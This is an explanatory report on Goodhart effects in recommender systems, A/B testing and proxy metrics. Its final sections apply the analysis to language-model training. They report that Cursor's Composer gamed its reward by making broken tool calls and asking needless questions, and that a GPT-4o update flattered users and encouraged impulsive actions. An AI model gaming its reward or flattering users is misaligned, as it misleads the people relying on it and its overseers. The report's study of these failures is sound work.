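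El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose suggestions affect what its user asks for next. They used a metric that underestimated this influence to compare 100,000 settings of the program. The metric had a 0.8 correlation with the goal, but the setting with the highest metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and they don't regard it as compelling evidence about real systems. But it shows that even when a metric correlates highly with the goal across all options, the option with the highest metric can do poorly on the goal.

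### Gaming by publishers and users

Publishers want their articles shown, whether or not readers benefit. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, model this conflict by giving each item on the list an owner who wants the system to choose it as often as possible. In every round:

1. Each owner privately learns the item's true features, such as how relevant it is to the current visitor.
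2. Each owner reports features to the system, and may lie.
3. The system sees only the reports and picks an item.
4. The system receives a reward that depends on the chosen item's true features, plus noise.

Lying about an item can get it shown more often, but does not make anyone like it more. For example, a shop that labels a polyester shirt "silk" may appear in more searches without offering a better shirt.

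In a *Nash equilibrium*, no owner can gain by changing strategy alone. Under LinUCB, the owners exaggerate in every such equilibrium until all items look about equally good, unless the problem is so easy that picking at random would do. The system's regret then grows in proportion to the number of visitors, so the loss per visitor never shrinks. Suppose that half of a page's visitors like sport and half like politics, and that 10% of them click on an article that matches their interest but only 2% click on the other. If both publishers label their articles as ideal for everybody, the page can only pick at random, and its click rate is 6% instead of 10%. Over 100,000 visitors, it loses 4,000 clicks.

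This trick would not have worked on Yahoo's version of LinUCB, because its features described the visitor and not the articles. A system is vulnerable when it relies on descriptions written by people with a stake in the outcome.

The proposed remedy is a "grim trigger", a term from game theory for a threat to stop cooperating for good. The system adds up the rewards that an item's reports led it to expect and compares them with the rewards it received. If the system already knows how features translate into rewards, it permanently removes an item when

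$$\text{expected total} > \text{received total} + 2\sqrt{n \log T},$$

where $n$ is the number of times it has shown the item and $T$ is the total number of visitors. The last term allows for bad luck. With 100,000 visitors, an item that promises a click rate of 10% and delivers 2% would be out after about 7,200 showings. If the system has to learn the relationship as it goes, it keeps a separate estimate for each item, so that one owner's lies cannot distort the judgment of another's item. It then removes an item only if even a pessimistic reading of its reports promised too much.

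With this threat in place, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of visitors, so the average loss per visitor shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that owners never make their items look worse than they are. Removing an item also hurts the site, because it can no longer show the item to visitors who would have liked it.

In a simulation, five items adjusted their reports over 20 periods of 10,000 rounds each. LinUCB did better than the new method in the first period, when all reports were honest. By the last period, LinUCB was almost as bad as picking at random, while the new method performed about as well as it had at the start.

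The grim trigger does not protect against clickbait. Exaggerated headlines attract clicks, so an item presented as having a 10% click rate will pass the test if it gets that rate, even if everyone who clicks is disappointed. Kleine Buening and colleagues addressed clickbait in an earlier model, in which publishers choose their own click rates but cannot change an article's value to people after they click.

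Users can also game the feedback loop. Suppose a shop's bandit learns to send a discount code to people who leave goods in their basket, with a purchase as the reward. Regular customers may work out that they can save money by leaving and waiting for the code. More purchases then follow a code, so the bandit sends more codes to people who would have paid full price.

### Goodhart effects and data errors

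The Bing ranking bug did increase searches and revenue, but a data error changes only the recorded figure. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which added code made Bing slightly slower to respond when a user clicked on a search result. Recorded clicks went up even though users were not clicking more, because the delay gave more click reports time to reach the server. A browser sends each report as a small request, and many browsers drop the request when the user leaves the page. Safari sometimes lost more than half of these reports.

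Errors can also make a successful change look like a failure. MSN once increased the number of pictures in a slide show from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. Some readers had become so active that the filter for automated traffic misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. After engineers corrected the filter, the results showed a large increase in engagement.

To distinguish a Goodhart effect from a logging error, engineers can ask whether the problem would remain if every record were perfect. Perfect logs would have prevented the errors that Microsoft's Decision Service team deliberately introduced into its data, but they would not make a bandit trained on clicks prefer article B. Fixing a Goodhart effect may require a different metric, weaker optimization or a rule against gaming.

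If a platform keeps every change that raises recorded clicks, it will tend to keep changes that slow the page down, because it favors errors in the log as well as real changes in what people did. Manheim and Garrabrant include this possibility in their extremal type of Goodhart's law, which covers instruments that give wrong readings in a particular range.

### Whether a Goodhart effect needs an agent

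According to Manheim and Garrabrant, selection pressure alone is enough to cause regressional and extremal failures, while causal failures require an intervention and adversarial failures require other agents. They count evolution as a form of selection pressure, so nobody has to do the selecting.

| Type | Where it enters the two loops | What it needs besides selection |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | choice of reward; picking winners from noisy tests | an imperfect metric |
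| Extremal | options unlike those in which people checked the metric | a supply of unusual options |
| Causal | changes that raise the metric by another route; a reward window that closes too soon | an intervention, which may be accidental |
| Adversarial | item descriptions, headlines and users' responses to offers | people or programs that respond to the rule |

The claim holds for regressional effects. Anyone who sorts a spreadsheet of test results and picks the top one is subject to the winner's curse, even though a spreadsheet is not an agent. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is the unavoidable error of using an imperfect measure, and that "Goodhart" should refer to things going wrong unexpectedly. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case answers this objection. When the gap between the metric and the goal is heavy-tailed, picking the top result can be worse than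 picking at random from the top tenth, even though nobody has intervened or cheated.

Extremal effects can occur only if the system has unusual options to choose from. MSN's bandit could choose only among a few dozen articles that editors had approved, so further optimization could not have found a more unusual one. On a testing platform, staff supply the unusual options, sometimes by mistake.

The ranking bug shows how little agency a system needs to cause harm. The bug raised queries and revenue at Bing by making the search results worse. Nobody intended this, but a simple rule that favoured more queries and revenue would have selected the buggy version. Every variant in an A/B test is an intervention, so a platform that selects among enough of them can end up raising its metric in a harmful way without anyone trying to.

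Adversarial effects require something that adapts, but it need not be the recommender, and it can be simple. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulation, the items improved their reports by gradient ascent, making small changes in whichever direction got them shown more often. They had no prior knowledge of the system and made no plans. They would still count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because they would have learned to report differently if other reports had worked better. Individual publishers may not even need to adapt. If they never changed their habits, but those who exaggerate earned more and stayed in business longer, selection alone would gradually fill the page with exaggeration.

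One version of the adversarial type does depend on the optimized system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, uses the term for a policy that manipulates its own proxy, and describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do so. LinUCB is weaker still, since its coefficients can only rank articles. Bing's platform came across a harmful way to raise revenue because of a bug, and another might not have turned up for years. A system that could plan and test its own ways of raising the metric could find harmful ones without such an accident.

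## How often short experiments mislead about long-run effects

A short test can favour a change that eventually drives people away, as the Bing ranking bug probably would have. The available evidence suggests that such results are rare among ordinary product changes. If they were common, companies that choose versions by short A/B tests would often make their products worse, even by their own long-term measures. Most known cases of misleading tests involve changes that trade quality for immediate activity, which a system that optimizes clicks is likely to favour.

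### What the platforms report

Sigerson and colleagues drew their conclusions from a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The group's standard problem was to use seven days of test data to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users after six months. Most participants did not consider sign reversals, in which a change raises a metric at first but lowers it later or vice versa, a widespread concern. They thought published work probably exaggerates how often reversals happen, because reversals are more interesting than stable results.

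Changes in the size of an effect are more common. When Pinterest tested badges, daily users soon rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Effects can also grow. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it has reached little more than a quarter of that size by the end of a two-week test.

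Sigerson and colleagues support the claim that reversals are rare by citing a 2012 statement from Microsoft's experimenters, who said they could not find a single test in which a significant effect in one direction had become a significant effect in the other. This definition of a reversal is demanding, since a clear gain that turned into a small, uncertain loss would not count.

The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,098 variants of the company's personalization algorithms. For each variant, it compared the measured difference from the control group over 63 days with a forecast of that difference from the first 14 days alone. The two led to the same statistical conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither) in about 95% of cases.

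That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the variants had no significant effect after 63 days, so a forecaster who always answered "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The forecast found no significant effect for about 86.5% of variants, 7.5 percentage points more than the 63-day results, so the two can agree on at most 92.5% of variants.

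Suppose that Netflix launches every variant with a significant gain. Of the variants it would launch based on the 14-day forecast, 79% would also have passed the 63-day test. Of those it would launch based on the 63-day test, 65% would also have been launched using the forecast. Using the forecast, it would not have launched any variant with a significant loss at 63 days. The main drawback of deciding early would therefore have been missing good changes, and Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for this by running more tests. It would need about 53% more tests to find the same gains, and a two-week cycle could allow up to four times as many.

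The study is less suited to finding reversals, because its 63-day result averages the whole period, including the first 14 days. If a variant raised viewing by 1% for 14 days and lowered it by 0.2% for the other 49, the average would still be a gain of about 0.07%. Some reversals also take longer than 63 days to appear.

### Reversals at Facebook, YouTube and Bing

Participants in the 2026 workshop named three areas where reversals are more likely. One is changes to the quality or relevance signals that a ranking algorithm uses. Another is "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is pricing tests in which the effect depends on how many days remain before the booked date. The best-documented cases are from the first area, and several also appear in an earlier workshop report, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham,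 Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group | after 1 month, activity up on most measures; impressions up about 0.4% | after 2 years, overall activity down |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | time spent falls | after a year, time spent above the control group's |
| YouTube lowers the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | after 3 weeks, watch time down 0.5% | by 3 months, watch time has recovered and risen above the holdout group's |
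| Bing deliberately makes its search results less relevant | people put more effort into rewording their queries | people gradually come back less often |

The quality terms in the first case are parts of Facebook's formula that push certain posts down the feed. Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest effect. The group that went without them was a *holdout*, a random set of users who don't get a feature that everyone else has. The one-month result comes from a 2019 internal Facebook document, and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the later fall, so it is unclear whether the fall was larger than the early gain.

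The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, in a book by the investor John Doerr. If YouTube had judged the change after three weeks by watch time alone, it would have kept the tabloid videos where they were.

In Bing's experiment, unlike its ranking bug, engineers worsened the results on purpose to learn how people would respond. Effort per task rose early and return visits fell later, so no single metric reversed. YouTube had a similar experience in 2012, when it began to rank videos by both clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. In such cases a company may need a different metric more than a longer test.

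### Ad load at Google and Pandora

Advertising gives the clearest measurements of how people's responses change over time. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes research at Google on "ads blindness", in which people who have seen many poor ads become less likely to click on any ad. People who have seen good ads become more likely to click, which is called "sightedness".

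Simply running a test for longer does not isolate this learning. Suppose that a group sees more ads than the control group for three months, and that the difference in clicks between the groups shrinks. The cause might be that people have learned to ignore ads, but it might also be the season or an unrelated change to the system. Google's researchers separated these explanations in two ways:

- *A post-period.* After the three months, both groups get the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they experienced earlier.
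- *A daily comparison group.* Every day, the system picks new people from the ordinary population and gives them the extra ads for that day only. They see the same ads as the long-term group but have a different history, so the difference between the two groups measures learning while the test is still running.

For ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially and at a common rate. Google used such studies to build an overall evaluation criterion (OEC) that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. It also halved the number of ads in its mobile search over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited users and the business, and they call the idea that more ads mean more money "misguided when taking the long view". They don't give revenue figures that would show when the effect on revenue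 changed sign. According to the abstract of the conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked on drove the learning.

The music service Pandora ran a larger and longer test, described in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It assigned almost 35 million listeners to different levels of advertising for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. The nine treatments combined three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Some slots had no suitable ad, but the highest group still heard more than twice as many ads as the lowest.

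In a Pandora experiment, people who heard more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to be listening at all in the final month. The effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize.

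A one-month test at Pandora would have shown correctly that extra ads reduce listening, but it could still have led to the wrong decision. If extra ads raised revenue per hour by 3% and the test showed a 1.5% fall in listening, total revenue would appear to rise by about 1.5%. If the fall in listening eventually tripled to 4.5%, total revenue would end up about 1.6% lower than without the extra ads. Counting sign reversals in listening alone would miss this case, so counts based on a single metric understate how often a longer test would change a decision.

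### What the exceptions share

In these cases people react to a change in two ways, at different speeds. A misleading headline gets a click at once, and an extra ad earns money as soon as it plays. It takes longer for people to learn that the headlines disappoint or that the music stops too often, and longer still for them to change their habits. A simple model adds the two reactions together:

$$E(t) = d + s\,\bigl(1 - 2^{-t/h}\bigr)$$

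Here $E(t)$ is the effect on a metric after time $t$, $d$ is the immediate effect, $s$ is the slow effect once it has fully developed, and $h$ is the time the slow effect takes to develop halfway. The sign of $E(t)$ eventually reverses if $s$ has the opposite sign to $d$ and is larger in magnitude.

Suppose that a change raises use by 1% at once, that the slow effect is −1.5%, and that $h$ is one month. After two weeks, use is still up by about 0.6%. The gain disappears after about seven weeks, and use settles at 0.5% below its original level. If the slow effect is −1.1% instead, the gain takes about three and a half months to disappear, and the final loss is only 0.1%. Small reversals are therefore the easiest to miss, because they appear late and few tests could detect them.

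A bandit is even less likely to detect the slow effect, since a ten-minute reward window like MSN's captures almost none of it. MSN's two-week check on sessions per user could have measured only the beginning of the effect.

The low overall frequency of reversals also depends on which changes companies test. Staff propose most of them, and few test how much clickbait readers will tolerate. Most large platforms also give quality a substantial weight in their rankings, which limits how far any one change can lower it. Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found negative correlations between quality and predicted engagement, and said that these were large. A process that searched harder for engagement, with fewer such limits, would probably find harmful options more often than the staff did, though past tests can't be used to estimate how much more often.

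### The short-run version of the target

The simplest remedy is to measure the long-run metric early. A company that cares about daily users in six months looks at the effect on daily users this week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. Statisticians call this early measurement an *autosurrogate*. Participants in the 2026 workshop agreed that it is often hard to improve on. They mostly judged methods by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run effect would, which is easier than predicting the size of that effect.

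An autosurrogate removes one source of error because it measures the same thing as the long-run target, rather than substituting clicks for return visits. It can still miss effects that reverse over time. At Facebook, activity rose after one month but fell after two years, so an early measure of activity would have given the wrong answer. Some targets also have no obvious short-term version. A one-week test has no natural equivalent of "used the product this month", and a two-week test of holiday bookings would record nothing for most people.

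### Surrogate indices

A *surrogate index* uses several early measurements to predict the long-run outcome. An analyst takes users whose long-run behaviour is already known and fits a model that predicts it from their first weeks. The model then makes a prediction for each user in a new test, and the analyst compares the average predictions for the treatment and control groups. The Netflix forecast was a simple version, which predicted each member's 63-day average from 14 daily values of the same metric:

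$$\hat\mu_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i1} + \beta_2 Y_{i2} + \dots + \beta_{14} Y_{i,14}$$

$Y_{it}$ is member $i$'s value on day $t$, and the weights $\beta$ come from past data.

For the comparison to give the true long-run effect, three things have to hold:

- The change must affect the long-run outcome only through the early measurements. If it annoys people in a way that does not yet show in their viewing, the index misses it.
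- Nothing unmeasured may influence both the early measurements and the outcome. People with a lot of free time watch more this week and are also more likely to be watching next year, so a model can mistake the effect of free time for an effect of watching.
- The relationship in the old data must also hold in the new test.

A permanent change to a product violates the first condition almost by definition, since it keeps affecting people after the test ends. Many workshop participants doubted that the other two conditions held on their own platforms.

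Clickbait shows how the errors can combine. In ordinary data, people who read more articles in their first two weeks are more likely to stay for a year, partly because people who like the site do both. If a new version uses misleading headlines to get people to open more articles, the index will predict that they will stay longer too, even if the headlines make them leave sooner. Researchers use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where an early measure gets the direction of the long-run effect wrong.

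Goli and colleagues used an experiment at Pandora to check estimates from non-experimental data. Several standard statistical methods gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. These methods suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them, because some people paid to avoid the interruptions.

Estimates from a surrogate index also tend to look more certain than they are. The index's predictions vary less between users than the real outcomes do, so the margins of error are narrow. But those margins cover only chance variation, not the error that arises if any of the three conditions fails.

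### Proxies fitted to past experiments

A company with many completed tests can check which early metrics moved in the same direction as the long-run metric when it changed the product. Because those tests assigned users at random, differences in users' free time distort the comparison much less.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-run metric. It equals

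$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the test, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the proxy's true effects across tests. A good proxy is both well aligned with the goal and easy to measure, and these two properties often conflict.

Suppose that return visits have a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, but their noise variance is eight times the variance of their true effects. Their quality is 0.9/√(1 + 8) = 0.30. Clicks have a correlation of only 0.6, but their ratio of noise variance to true variance is 0.44, so their quality is 0.6/√(1 + 0.44) = 0.50. In a test with 100 times as many users, both ratios fall by a factor of 100, and quality rises to 0.87 for return visits and 0.60 for clicks. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test, which is the main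 conclusion of Tripuraneni and colleagues. They applied their method, which can also combine several proxies, to 307 past tests of a recommendation system.

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, found the same conflict among 70 metrics in more than 300 tests of a large recommendation system. They looked for weighted combinations of metrics that could not become more sensitive without becoming less aligned with the number of daily users, the company's main target. In more than 500 later tests, one such combination produced a significant result 8.5 times as often as the short-run number of daily users. When the long-run number changed significantly, the combination detected the change in 72% of cases, compared with about 40% for the short-run number.

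In those 500 tests, the proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the target. In other analyses, Zito and colleagues had seen this happen in less than 1% of experiments. That is the most direct estimate of how often such proxies mislead. At a company that runs 10,000 tests a year, a 1% rate would mean 100 cases a year. But "long-term" here means the last seven days of a 30-day test, and 30 days in, Facebook's holdout group was still more active than other users.

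Other teams have used past tests to check a whole decision rule. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared its existing proxy with a new one on 123 past tests. For each proxy, Netflix estimated how much the main metric would have improved if it had used that proxy to decide which changes to launch. The new proxy did better, and Netflix adopted it and has since computed it for 257 tests.

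Fitting a proxy to past tests can exaggerate how well it predicts the long-run outcome. If chance puts slightly more heavy users in the treatment group, that group will have both more clicks and more return visits, even when the change does nothing. Over many tests with small effects, clicks will then seem to predict return visits. Analysts can show this by shuffling the group labels at random, which removes any real effect but leaves the apparent relationship in place. One solution is to split each test's users in half and measure the effect on clicks in one half and on return visits in the other, because the chance differences in the two halves are independent.

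Such corrections don't help when a new test is unlike the old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true effects in new tests come from the same distribution as in past ones. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, although they found no significant evidence against it in their data. A participant in the 2026 workshop described how it can fail once people start to aim for the proxy. Suppose past tests show that people who are active on day 7 are also active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. This would raise day-7 activity but remove the reason it used to predict later use. For this reason, Zito and colleagues recommend refitting proxies regularly, and their company does so every five or six months.

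### Blending and scoring proxies

When a test measures both the main metric and a proxy, Chou proposes deciding by a weighted average of the two effects, with more weight on the main metric in larger tests. Chou calculated the weights for a Netflix programme with plays as the main metric and clicks as the proxy, using 15 tests with 50 variants. With fewer than about 2 million people per group, the best rule used clicks alone. Plays got 48% of the weight at 5 million people per group and about 90% at 25 million.

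The weight shifts because a larger test makes a proxy more misleading in one respect. Suppose a change increases clicks but has no effect on plays. A large test is more likely than a small one to detect the extra clicks, which would lead to a launch under a clicks-only rule. In Chou's simulations, these false launches became more common as tests grew. When the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, Chou's assumptions imply that a change with no effect on plays would launch 28% of the time with 1,000 people per group and 45% of the time with 20,000. Blending the two metrics reduces this error, but it can't reveal an effect on plays that begins after the test.

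An overall average can also hide groups for whom a proxy fails. More watch time might predict loyalty among new users but fatigue among heavy ones. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) scores proxies by combining their correlation with the long-run outcome, how often they have the right sign, and how often they point the wrong way within particular user groups. The best proxies led to the right decision in 98.4% of cases, on average.

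Amudala's 80 tests, constructed from two public datasets, are weak evidence for the proxies, because launching was the right decision in 79 of them. Following the best proxies would have meant launching all 80, which is no better than launching everything without looking at the data. A more useful result is that, in the video dataset, the best proxies had the wrong sign in 68% of the groups examined, even though they had the right sign overall in 29 of 30 tests.

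### Long-running holdout groups

The remaining remedy is to measure for longer. Facebook kept a group of users without its quality terms for two years and learned that removing the terms eventually reduced activity. A company can also maintain a *cumulative holdout*, a group that receives none of the changes launched over a period. Zito and colleagues call this the best tool they have found for checking proxies. If a proxy implies that a year of launches raised the number of daily users by 5%, but comparison with the holdout shows a gain of 1%, the proxy overstates the effect. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

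A cumulative holdout can't show which of the year's launches caused the harm, since it measures only their combined effect. The product may also keep changing during the test, as a bandit does, so the version people use in month 12 is not the one they started with.

Holdouts also miss effects that reach everybody. If a new ranking rewards misleading headlines, publishers will write more of them, and people in the holdout group will see those headlines too. Both groups may become less satisfied while the difference between them stays at zero. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that long-term tests of chronological feeds measured effects on readers, but not on their peers or on the people who supply the content.

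### How far to trust the estimate

The evidence that reversals are rare is limited and selective. Only about seven of the platforms were known to run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, and Google's models of ads blindness had very few data points. Teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and save long tests for their most important changes, so the changes with long-run data are not a representative sample of all changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on the subject.

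Most of the paper's authors work, or have worked, for companies that depend on short tests, so they know things outsiders don't but also have a reason to think well of the method. They may be right that reversals are published too often because they attract attention. But companies also have reasons to keep quiet about launches that harmed users, and some of what the public knows about Facebook's experiments comes from leaked documents.

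### Retention and welfare

All of these studies check a short-run metric against a long-run one that matters to the company, usually retention or revenue. That long-run metric may also be a poor guide to what is good for users. Ranking by predicted engagement, for example, increases retention. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people with mostly chronological feeds used the product less, and that the difference lasted for months or years. In one published experiment from 2020, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

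In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed Twitter users about the tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected and those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking amplified emotional tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose. The study did not follow people for months, so it cannot show whether they would eventually have left. It does show that a ranking can get engagement without giving people more of what they say they want.

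Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences would reduce angry and partisan content but might show people more of what they already agree with. Platforms have also found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

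Some companies have tried to measure well-being directly. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking typically affects such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 answers in each group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 157,000. A ranking change could therefore make hundreds of millions of people slightly worse off without producing a statistically significant result in a survey of ordinary size.

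Tests that compare two rankings also leave out the option of not using the product. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) had randomly chosen people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These people spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. Facebook's retention metric would fall by the same amount whether a person watched television alone or socialized instead.

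## What changes when a language model supplies the actions or the experiments

MSN's bandit could do its readers little harm, partly because editors had approved every article on its list. A language model needs no such list, because it writes its output one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and any text it can write is a possible action. By 2026, several companies that run large recommenders had also given language models much of the A/B testing work that their staff used to do.

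### One rating per response

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely. This has the form of a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context, the whole response as the action, and the rating as the reward. As on a news page, the learner gets no rating for responses the model didn't write.

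The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

One could also treat each token as an action, which would make writing a response a full reinforcement learning problem with a reward after the last token. But nothing outside the text changes while the model writes, so with a single rating at the end, the possible responses rank in the same order whether the action is a token or the whole response.

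With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. LinUCB can score all 30 articles and choose the one with the highest score, but no program could score every response. A language model instead samples each token from learned probabilities, which makes it amortized in Millidge's sense. This sampling is also how the model explores. Uniformly random choices, like those of epsilon-greedy, would produce gibberish, so the model mostly explores responses similar to those it already tends to write.

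Old logs are much less useful for language models than they were at MSN. If an update makes each token of a 100-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 131 times as likely. An estimate by inverse propensity scoring would then depend on a few records with very large weights, so developers prefer fresh responses from the current model.

A language model stops resembling a contextual bandit when its response affects the next prompt. In a long conversation, each new prompt includes the model's earlier responses and the user's reactions. A model that uses tools can delete a file that its next command needs. If developers still rate each response separately, the learner is myopic and ignores these later effects, as a news bandit does when the same readers return every day. If developers credit a response with what happens later in the conversation, they are doing full reinforcement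 learning, and the model can learn to give up a good rating now for a better one later.

### Live updates at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains a model called Tab in almost exactly the bandit form. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts or ignores. To explain the reward, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, use a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

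$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever that chance is below 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The learner uses a policy gradient method, in the same family as REINFORCE, so it needs data from the current version of the model. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. It handled more than 400 million requests a day, or over 25 million per update.

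The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from withholding suggestions that programmers did not want.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a programmer's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for regressions. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

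Composer's training also produced two ways of raising the reward without better work:

- *Broken tool calls.* The training program discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model began to make broken calls, which never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
- *Unnecessary questions.* Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and bad edits lowered it. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Engineers noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward.

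The broken calls resemble the logging errors at Microsoft, because complete records would have prevented them. The questions are a Goodhart effect, since the records were accurate but the reward was wrong. In both cases the model itself generated the actions that exploited the fault. LinUCB could have exploited a fault like this only if an editor had happened to put a suitable article on the list. The model doesn't need to plan the exploit either, because if training makes failed attempts less likely and never penalizes broken calls, broken calls become relatively more common.

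Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because real users with work to do are less forgiving than a simulation. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. This is true, but the condition is hard to meet. A programmer will notice missing code, but people who ask for an opinion of their business plan may be pleased with an answer that harms them.

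### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of its models in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored its use for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday the 27th, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

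OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer follow-up describes several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

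A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.85. If user ratings have 30% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.675. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.725 to 0.70. The order flips at about 44%, so two changes that are harmless separately can cross that point together.

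OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report flattery, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluations and A/B tests, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

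The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on user ratings. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and that model will do better in an A/B test that counts ratings. More participants would have made the result more certain without removing this bias. The testers' unease was useful because they were judging the model in a different way.

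OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. In its first account, it had said it would revise how it used feedback, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would address the short horizon, but people might stay satisfied for months with a model that flatters them.

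OpenAI published no figures for the A/B tests or for how often the model flattered people, so readers cannot tell from its accounts how much of the problem came from user ratings.

### Models trained on simulated users

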